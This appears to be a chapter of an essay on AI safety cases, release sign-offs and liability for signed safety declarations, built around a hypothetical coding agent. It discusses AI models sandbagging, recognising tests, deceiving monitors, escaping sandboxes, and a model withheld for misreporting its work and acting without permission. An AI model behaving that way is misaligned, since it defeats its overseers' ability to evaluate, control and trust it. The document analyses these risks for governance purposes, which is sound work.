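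Finally, testers may fail to draw out an ability that the model has, often because they lack time, tools or computing budget. A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

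More test runs would not solve this. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for setting limits on bias, but reject using them to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A signer can therefore put much more weight on a test that found a danger than on one that found nothing.

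### Building a safety case

To support conclusions that tests alone cannot, engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have used the method for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about it for frontier AI as still "nascent". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the modest principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

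Writing a safety case takes a lot of work. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for future models in 2024 and warned that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. The company thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and wanted instead an argument that people could check, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case for Fettle 4 would begin with a top claim, such as "build 4.1, with its production safeguards, is safe enough for businesses to use on code they have backed up". Nobody can test that claim directly, so the team breaks it into testable sub-claims. For each one, it records the evidence, the assumptions linking it to the sub-claim, and any doubts. In the extract below, an "attempt" is any unauthorized attempt by the agent to delete or disclose data or alter a live system. The "blocker" is a separate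 program that checks each command before it runs.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an attempt in at most 1 in 100,000 runs | 300,000 test runs without one | Test tasks resemble customers' tasks | The agent may have recognised the tests |
| The blocker misses at most 1 in 1,000 attempts | It stopped all 3,000 harmful commands in a test set | Real attempts look like those in the set | The agent might bury a deletion in a long script |
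| Attackers cannot easily turn the agent against a customer | Hired hackers attacked it for six weeks, and engineers closed every route they found | The hackers were as good as real attackers | One new technique could reopen several routes |
| Staff can switch the agent off within an hour of a serious failure | Four unannounced drills | Somebody notices the failure | Customers may not notice a quiet leak of data |

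The first two rows show why the method is attractive. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 100 million, the limit that would otherwise take 300 million test runs, and the team has got there with 303,000 trials. (Its confidence falls a little, to about 90%, because either of the two 95% limits could be wrong.)

But Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too. The multiplication is valid only if the blocker stops the agent's real attempts as reliably as it stopped the commands in the test set. If most of the agent's dangerous attempts are long scripts and the blocker misses one in ten of those, the limit becomes one in a million, or up to ten serious incidents a day. The signer should therefore spend more time on whether the blocker catches long scripts than on the 300,000 clean runs.

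Somebody has to deal with each doubt. The team could collect a few thousand long scripts containing hidden deletions and run them through the blocker. If the blocker catches them all, the team records the result and closes the doubt. If the team has no time to run this test before release, the doubt stays open and belongs in the annex of objections that the signer declares they have read.

The team must also ask whether every sub-claim could be true and the top claim still false. For example, Fettle 4 might write a payments page with a security hole that thieves find six months later. The agent would have had permission for everything it did, so none of the four rows covers the loss. No list of hazards can be proved complete, and a more capable system has more ways to cause harm that nobody has listed.

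The evidence is worthless unless the company shipped the same build it tested. An engineer at the company can easily check this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and shipped builds. Tang (2026) complains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders generally can't, because developers do not publish such fingerprints with frontier models.

### Three arguments and what defeats them

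Most safety cases for AI rest on a mix of three arguments: the model can't cause the harm, safeguards would prevent it, or the model isn't inclined to cause it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls these inability, control and trustworthiness. It adds a fourth argument for the future, which relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Inability is the argument that takes the least work to maintain, since a model that cannot help design a novel weapon needs no safeguard against doing so. Anthropic used it when it placed Opus 5.5 below its CB-2 threshold. A single demonstration of the missing ability defeats the argument. So does strong evidence that the testers did not try hard enough, or that customers can supply what the model lacks, for instance by connecting it to better tools. The argument also tends to stop holding as models improve. OpenAI could no longer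 make it for cyberattacks once it concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold.

A developer in that position has to base its safety argument on safeguards, and the evidence comes from people or other models trying to get past them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what a model can do during training, virtual machines around those sandboxes, and network barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to break out.

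That argument fails if an attacker gets past the safeguards, if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, or if several safeguards share a weakness. The developer also has to show that the safeguards it tested are the ones in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now uses several layers of safeguards so that another may hold if one fails. But a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at deceiving a monitor, so the layers could fail together.

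The argument from inclination is the hardest to support. For an example of what it would take, consider four claims that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess inside OpenAI, as reported by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
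- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims support each other well. If a model learned to behave well only during tests, its record in internal use might show this, and if its reasoning is readable, investigators have a chance of catching a plan before the model acts on it. But finding no attempts in internal use is weak evidence unless the fourth claim is true.

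Researchers can also look inside the model with probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most alarms are false when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptions. The probe catches 95 to 99 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Probes also have to detect kinds of deception that researchers didn't use to build them. Seth and Sankarapu consider interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, too immature to close the gap alone.

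OpenAI admits in its November post that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and therefore depends on sandboxing and monitoring during training. It adds that alignment becomes more important in deployment, as the model gains wider access. So the developer has to rely more on the weakest of the three arguments at about the time somebody would sign.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

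OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes using this method well before release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

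The documentation would cover alignment during training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists some of the details. Developers would track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and would set thresholds for blocking a run. They would hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

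The procedure around the document is more unusual. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member must look for holes in the case, independently estimate the risk, and present both in a written dissent. The training team must respond, and then senior leaders review the case. Each leader can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

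That last rule would be worth copying for deployment because it allows for a safety case to stop being true, much like the expiry conditions proposed for the statement on Fettle 4. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they do not give the signer of a release statement a complete safety case.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of its current practice, but that even all the measures together would not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the reliance on lists of known problems. He also wanted the company to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. He has a point, because 50 failed escape attempts by an agent are strong evidence against the inclination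 argument, even if the sandbox held.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested an industry-wide rule requiring companies to prove they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. They did not say how anyone would enforce it, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In some older industries, safety cases have fallen short of such proof.

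### Paperwork and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was already safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make clear to its customer how many remained when it presented the work. QinetiQ, the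 independent adviser, supported the result without checking it properly.

Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 programs, thinks the problem is more fundamental than carelessness. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer trying to show that the system is unsafe will look in different places. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases improve safety. AI developers have even stronger reasons for bias than BAE's engineers had, because finishing the safety case may be the last step before a launch that competitors are about to match.

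Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include the search Leveson wants. In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) proposed measuring confidence by the doubts that engineers have raised and eliminated, not by the amount of supporting evidence. By this measure, 300,000 clean runs add little to the case for Fettle 4 until somebody has dealt with the possibility that the agent recognised the tests. OpenAI applies a similar idea in its written dissents by giving one person the job of finding what is wrong.

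The reply is persuasive, but the Nimrod case shows its limit. BAE's engineers had recorded many doubts as open hazards, but nobody with the authority to ground the aircraft insisted on an answer. Adversarial review also failed, because QinetiQ was the independent adviser in name but did little of the work. Recorded doubts therefore help only if an unresolved one can delay the decision, and a reviewer helps only if given time. After leaving OpenAI, Robinson wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it went from one launch to the next. If he is right, a dissent written in the last two days before a training run will not correct much.

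Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be renamed "risk cases", kept short and easy to understand, and written by the people who operate the system. A signer can apply that advice by asking for a single page listing the five doubts that most worry the team, who closed each one and why. A company can also test its reviewers by planting a few errors in a draft case, such as a test result from the wrong build. If the reviewers miss most of them, the signer should not be reassured by their approval of the rest.

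### When the evidence is inconclusive

Even a good safety case for a frontier model will usually leave some serious doubts. The signer can then narrow the statement until the evidence covers it. For Fettle 4, the company might start with customers who together make 10,000 runs a day. If the 10,000 clean tests were representative, the agent should fail at most about three times a day, few enough for staff to investigate each failure. A month without a failure would add 300,000 runs of real customer work and lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000. The company could then admit more customers.

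A gradual release works for accidents that customers can survive and report, but not for a harm that must never happen even once. A company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot release the model gradually, because it cannot recall the copies.

Where the possible harm is severe, the signer can ask for safeguards as if the risk were real. OpenAI did this with Astra in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence that the model might be Critical as preliminary, but the company still tightened security and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.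 Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would have spent that money and delayed some of its research for nothing.

When a developer relies on safeguards to justify deployment, the signer needs evidence that the safeguards work. For example, a signer might accept the argument that "we don't know whether the model can do this, but the monitor would catch it." If nobody has seriously attacked the monitor, the doubt about the model remains unresolved.

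The last option is to refuse to sign. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These results were clear, and they came from comparing models, the purpose such tests suit best. The decision is harder when a model has no bad results but there is an unresolved doubt about a catastrophe. If a narrower release would not contain the harm and no tested safeguard would stop it, the signer should refuse, even though the team can fairly say that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. The refusal should state the doubt and the evidence that would settle it, so that the team knows what to work on next.

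## Choosing the signer and protecting refusal

If the signer refuses to sign for Fettle 4, the refusal will hold up the launch only if the company cannot launch without that person's signature. The company therefore has to decide who signs, and what happens if that person refuses, before the test results arrive and people start to want a particular answer.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of the evidence | Power to stop the release | Personal stake in releasing |
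|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mostly second-hand | Almost complete | Very large: shares, reputation, investors' expectations |
| Chief technology officer | Good on how the system works, patchier on the doubts about it | Considerable, but the chief executive can overrule | Large, and usually runs the teams that built the system |
| Safety lead | The best overview of tests and open doubts | Often only advisory | Smaller, but usually owns shares and reports to someone who wants the launch |
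| Board committee | Depends on what managers present | Can overrule the chief executive, if it meets in time | Smaller for directors who own few shares |
| Responsible engineer | Deep, but on one part of the system | Little outside that part | A job, and often shares |

SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign. Such a signer has authority, but a chief technology officer would be assessing their own department's work. The safety lead is more independent of the product, but not of the company's finances. Suppose Fettle's safety lead holds shares worth $2 million, and withholding the product would reduce the company's value by 10%. Refusing to sign would cost the safety lead $200,000, in addition to any damage to their career.

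No candidate has both the knowledge and the power the role needs, so it would be better to require signatures from both the safety lead and the chief executive before any release. Airlines do this when they require the captain and the dispatcher to each believe the flight is safe. The safety lead and the chief executive might each assume the other has checked, but this is less likely if they sign for different things. The safety lead would sign that the annexes are complete and the evidence supports the statement, and the chief executive would sign that the remaining risk is worth taking. A board committee, such as the one the White House accord calls for, is better suited to hearing a dispute between them than to signing.

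### Sub-certification

A chief executive cannot personally check 300,000 test runs. American executives faced a similar problem after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports. Many first asked the managers below them to sign statements about their own divisions, a practice called sub-certification.

At best, this brings bad news to someone who can act on it. Before the safety lead signs for Fettle 4, the head of testing might certify that Annex A lists every severe failure. The head of monitoring might certify that the blocker in use is the same one the testers attacked. A manager who knows about a missing test then has to disclose it, refuse to sign, or lie.

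Collecting signatures from managers can also protect the people at the top from blame. Suppose thirty managers receive the same paragraph on a Friday afternoon, confirming that they know of no material problems, and all thirty sign. If the AI agent later wipes a hospital's records, the chief executive can produce thirty signatures from people who had less power to delay the launch.

Thirty signatures also give less assurance than they seem to. If each manager is 98% likely to be right that their own part is sound, and their errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are right is only about 55%. Some faults also don't lie within any one manager's part. On the 737 MAX, the danger came from how the software, a single sensor and the pilots' reactions combined.

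A company can tell which kind of sub-certification it has by counting the exceptions managers report. If thirty managers working on a new kind of product report no doubts at all, the form is probably discouraging them from doing so. Each manager should certify only work they controlled, and should be asked what they would want to know before signing for the whole system. The senior signer should answer every exception in writing, and should not be able to escape responsibility by adding "in reliance on my staff" to the final statement.

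### Who approves a release at three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it, the two officials make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can elect a majority of the board, and its members own no Anthropic shares.

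The board and the trust normally just receive the decision, but their approval is required when an argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The policy does not name anyone to judge when the role is major, so the two executives may in practice decide whether they need anyone else's consent. The trust gained some independent leverage in April 2026, when Anthropic let it request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

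The officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy does not require a signed public statement for each release, so the arrangement falls short of a release attestation. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although it also promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, which is when a second signature would matter.

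OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", to one person, who is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. But that person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

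For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, redacting where it thinks necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code, adds that OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The newer framework assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

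In its older framework, OpenAI predicted that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting it after determining that Astra might already have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, and an appropriate corporate governance body must find that case adequate. The company has named several such bodies, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Committees can draw on more expertise than one executive has, but the framework does not identify a person who accepts the risk or a route for overruling a council. If a release went badly,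 outsiders would struggle to tell whose judgment had failed.

Of the three, Anthropic comes closest to requiring two consents, and only OpenAI states plainly that its safety advisers cannot block a release. Readers would therefore learn what OpenAI's advisory group thought from an attestation it signed, but the chief executive could still go ahead with a release if the group refused to sign.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

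In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been days or weeks away, and the announcement came the day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

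Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on permission and honest reporting (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up lazily at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A model that gives up less easily may also be more inclined to carry on without permission, though OpenAI has not said that this was the cause.

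It is less clear who made the decision. The press accounts attribute it to the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee would have made it on the advisory group's recommendation. But that framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, while the reported failings concerned honesty and permission, so the decision may have come through a different review. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and wrote that its judgments about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not establish that the group reviewed this one.

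The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a finished model, even at an awkward moment. It is much weaker evidence that a safety lead's refusal would stop a launch the chief executive wanted, because nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone senior was determined to proceed. OpenAI was also giving up only an upgrade, since it already had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, on the market.

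### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA and one of its contractors faced that test on the evening of 27 January 1986. Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA managers about the launch of Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site, and cold would make the rubber O-rings between the booster's segments stiffer and slower to seal the joints.

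Two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, led the case against launching. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had blown past O-rings and left more soot than on any other flight. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch if the seals were colder than that.

NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past a seal at 75°F, which made the link with temperature look weak. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule the night before a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's engineers could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. They had also focused on flights with damaged seals, although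 including the many warm flights without damage would have strengthened their case.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again, without success. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said that they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers.

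NASA asked for a signed, written version of the new recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would normally have signed it, but he refused. Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page to Florida. In it he acknowledged that the colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but he called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launch. McDonald kept arguing, and also warned of ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters.

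Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission later found that the officials who gave the final approval had not known about Thiokol's original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

McDonald's refusal delayed the paperwork by a few minutes because someone else at Thiokol had the authority to sign, and the signed page did not show that McDonald had declined. A refusal protects the public only if nobody else can quietly sign instead. The company behind Fettle 4 should name its signers before testing ends. It should allow a substitute only if the board agrees after reading the written refusal, which should stay attached to the statement. The board might still choose to launch, but it would know the signer's objections.

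After McDonald told the commission what had happened, Thiokol also punished him by taking away much of his responsibility. The company restored him after members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign of the booster joints.

### Flight readiness since Challenger

NASA already had readiness reviews and signed certifications in 1986, so a lack of forms did not cause the Challenger accident. Its later reforms dealt more with how it handles disagreement. Contractors and NASA organisations still certify that their parts of a mission are ready, and they list any exceptions they must resolve before launch. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA also strengthened its technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who do not depend on the project manager for their budget or promotion.

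At NASA, a person who believes a decision is wrong, and thinks the matter is serious enough, can register a formal dissent. The dissenter and the decision-maker write down the facts they agree on and their competing positions, then take the dispute to the next level of management. It can go as high as the administrator.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded "no-go" positions before a shuttle launch, because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the orbiter. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Neither appealed further, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight went well. Griffin had accepted the risk knowing about their objections, and he put his own name to the decision.

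A more recent mission tested both the sign-off process and the handling of dissent. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts on its first crewed flight, which NASA and Boeing had cleared despite a known small helium leak. On the way to the space station, more leaks appeared and five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed, although four later recovered. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew home safely. NASA's engineers could not predict the thrusters' behaviour well enough to be sure, and in August the organisations at NASA's readiness review supported sending the capsule back empty. It landed without trouble in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

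The empty capsule's safe landing does not show that the refusal was a mistake, because a risky flight can still end safely. In 1986 the engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. In 2024 NASA wanted proof that the return was safe, and refused when it did not get it. Refusing was much easier because NASA had another way to bring the astronauts back.

The certification before launch worked less well. Starliner had suffered thruster failures on earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA let it fly with a crew before anyone fully understood them. In February 2026 the agency classified the mission as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its new administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed leadership and decision-making as well as hardware, and said that arguments over the return had descended into unprofessional conduct, despite NASA's dissent procedure.

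### When nobody wants to sign

A company that makes refusal easy also needs people who will sign for a sound product. British flat owners faced a shortage of such people after the Grenfell Tower fire in London in June 2017, which spread through the building's combustible cladding and killed 72 people.

Mortgage lenders wanted to know which other buildings had dangerous walls, so in December 2019 their trade bodies and the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) introduced a form called EWS1, short for "external wall system". Each form covers a whole building for five years. The signer chooses option A if the wall materials are unlikely to support combustion, and option B if combustible materials are present. Under option B, the signer must also judge whether the fire risk is low enough to need no repairs (B1) or not (B2).

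The form was for blocks taller than 18 metres. But in January 2020 government advice extended concern about external walls to buildings of any height, and lenders began to ask for forms on much lower blocks, including some without cladding. Experts disagreed about how much combustible material was tolerable, and assessors had no common method for deciding. An engineer who signed B1 for a block of 100 flats worth £300,000 each would be vouching, for a modest fee, for £30 million of property and the safety of everyone who lived there.

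Insurers disliked those terms, and many excluded fire safety from the professional indemnity policies that pay claims against engineers and surveyors, or raised their prices sharply. Without insurance, many qualified people would not sign, and those who did had good reason to choose B2 when in doubt. By common estimates, Britain had fewer than 300 chartered fire engineers to begin with. Owners who could not get a form often could not sell, because buyers could not get a mortgage.

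The government first tried to increase the supply of signers, offering nearly £700,000 in November 2020 to train up to 2,000 more assessors. RICS then reduced demand with its 2021 guidance, which set out which buildings needed a form based on their height and the type and amount of cladding. The government estimated that nearly 500,000 leaseholders would no longer need one.

The standard changed in January 2022, when the government withdrew its earlier advice and the British Standards Institution published PAS 9980, a method for appraising the fire risk of external walls. The assessor considers the wall together with the rest of the building, including its height, escape routes and access for firefighters, and rates the risk as low, medium or high. The rating still requires judgment, but an assessor who is later challenged on it can point to a recognised method. Later that year the government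 opened a state-backed insurance scheme for qualified assessors who could not get adequate commercial cover.

It is hard to say how much these two measures achieved, because Parliament also shielded many leaseholders from repair costs in 2022. Lenders needed the signature less once they knew who would pay, and in January 2023 six large lenders began to accept flats in affected blocks without an EWS1 form if a developer or government scheme would pay for the repairs, or if the law protected the leaseholder.

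The outside verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could face the same problem as Britain's fire engineers. They too would earn a fee for judging a risk that experts dispute, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any of them could pay. If their insurers exclude AI catastrophes, lawmakers may end up requiring opinions that few competent people are willing to sign.

### What a signer needs

Fettle's safety lead needs direct access to the evidence, including raw logs and failed tests, and to the engineers who ran those tests, without needing a manager's permission. Anthropic commits to sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide a damaging result from the people who would recognise it. A signer would need more than the summary that OpenAI's employees may request.

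The signer needs a guaranteed minimum time to decide. Without one, they will get whatever time is left before the launch date, and nobody should have to settle a question like Thiokol's in half an hour. The company could allow at least five working days between the final build and the signature, and restart the count if engineers change anything that affects the evidence.

A refusal should go to the board in the signer's own words, along with the chief executive's reply. For a year afterwards, only the board should be able to dismiss the signer, cut their pay or move them to another job. Companies can also abolish a post without dismissing its holder. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.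 If a reorganisation abolishes the signer's post, the release should wait until the board appoints a successor.

The law gives only part of this protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. That helps a safety lead who has discovered a concealed test result, but it may not protect one who has nothing to report and refuses to sign because they consider the evidence too weak. American trucking law offers a better model. It bars employers from punishing drivers who refuse to drive a vehicle because they reasonably fear it would cause serious injury. A law on AI attestations could protect a reasonable refusal to sign in the same way.

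Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches of its policy, and to send reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These are sensible commitments, but the board can amend the policy that contains them, so a signer should ask for the same terms in an employment contract.

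Indemnity, the company's promise to cover a signer's legal costs and damages, is the hardest protection to get right. Without it, a sensible person may refuse to sign even for a good product, as the fire engineers did. But if the company pays for everything, including the consequences of a lie, the signer's only risk may be to their career if they refuse. British financial regulators deal with part of this problem by forbidding firms to pay employees' regulatory fines.

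For Fettle 4, the company should pay for the signer's legal defence and any liability for honest mistakes, and recover the money if a court finds that the signer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement. It should also pay the signer the same bonus whether or not Fettle 4 launches.

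## Checking the declaration and punishing false ones

Fettle's owner can recover money from a dishonest signer only if a court finds that the signed statement was false. The key sentence is "I believe build 4.1 is safe enough for businesses to use on code they have backed up." A hospital that loses its records can't prove this sentence false by pointing to the loss, because the signer predicted some serious incidents. American courts have long dealt with similar sentences in documents companies write for investors, and in 2015 the Supreme Court explained when such sentences are false.

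### When a statement of belief is false

Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. The company is liable if that document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The funds did not have to prove that Omnicare meant to deceive anyone.

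An appeals court had let the case go ahead because Omnicare's belief might simply have been wrong. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the ban on false statements was not an invitation to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions, according to the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*.

A declaration that begins "I believe" can still be false. The U.S. Supreme Court held that every statement of opinion affirms that the speaker holds the belief, so the statement is untrue if the speaker does not. It is also untrue if it contains a false statement of fact. If Fettle's signer writes that the agent is safe enough "because the blocker stopped all 3,000 harmful commands", but the blocker stopped only 2,940, the signer has misstated a fact, even if they sincerely believe the agent is safe enough.

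An opinion can also mislead by omission. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Securities* (2015), a company is liable if it omits material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement, read fairly and in context. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But Skadden's *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Pleading Standard* (2015) notes that a company need not disclose every fact "cutting the other way", because investors understand that people often weigh competing facts to reach an opinion. For example, if six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company need not disclose those doubts.

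By this reasoning, Fettle's signer could leave out one tester's complaint about the wording of a task, but not a warning from the head of security that the blocker misses one in ten long scripts.

Judges decide what a reader would expect partly from industry custom. Investors know roughly how a company checks whether its contracts are legal, but no comparable custom exists for what an executive does before calling an AI agent safe enough. A signer who had done almost nothing could therefore argue that the declaration implied no particular inquiry. The draft for Fettle 4 prevents that argument by listing what the signer read and whom they asked.

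Six other justices joined Kagan's reasoning on omissions, according to Pillsbury's *Supreme Court to Securities Issuers*. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that an opinion usually implies no particular level of investigation, but he made an exception for experts, such as a jeweller estimating a stone's value (Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*). A safety lead who signs a declaration about an AI model is presumably closer to an expert in this sense.

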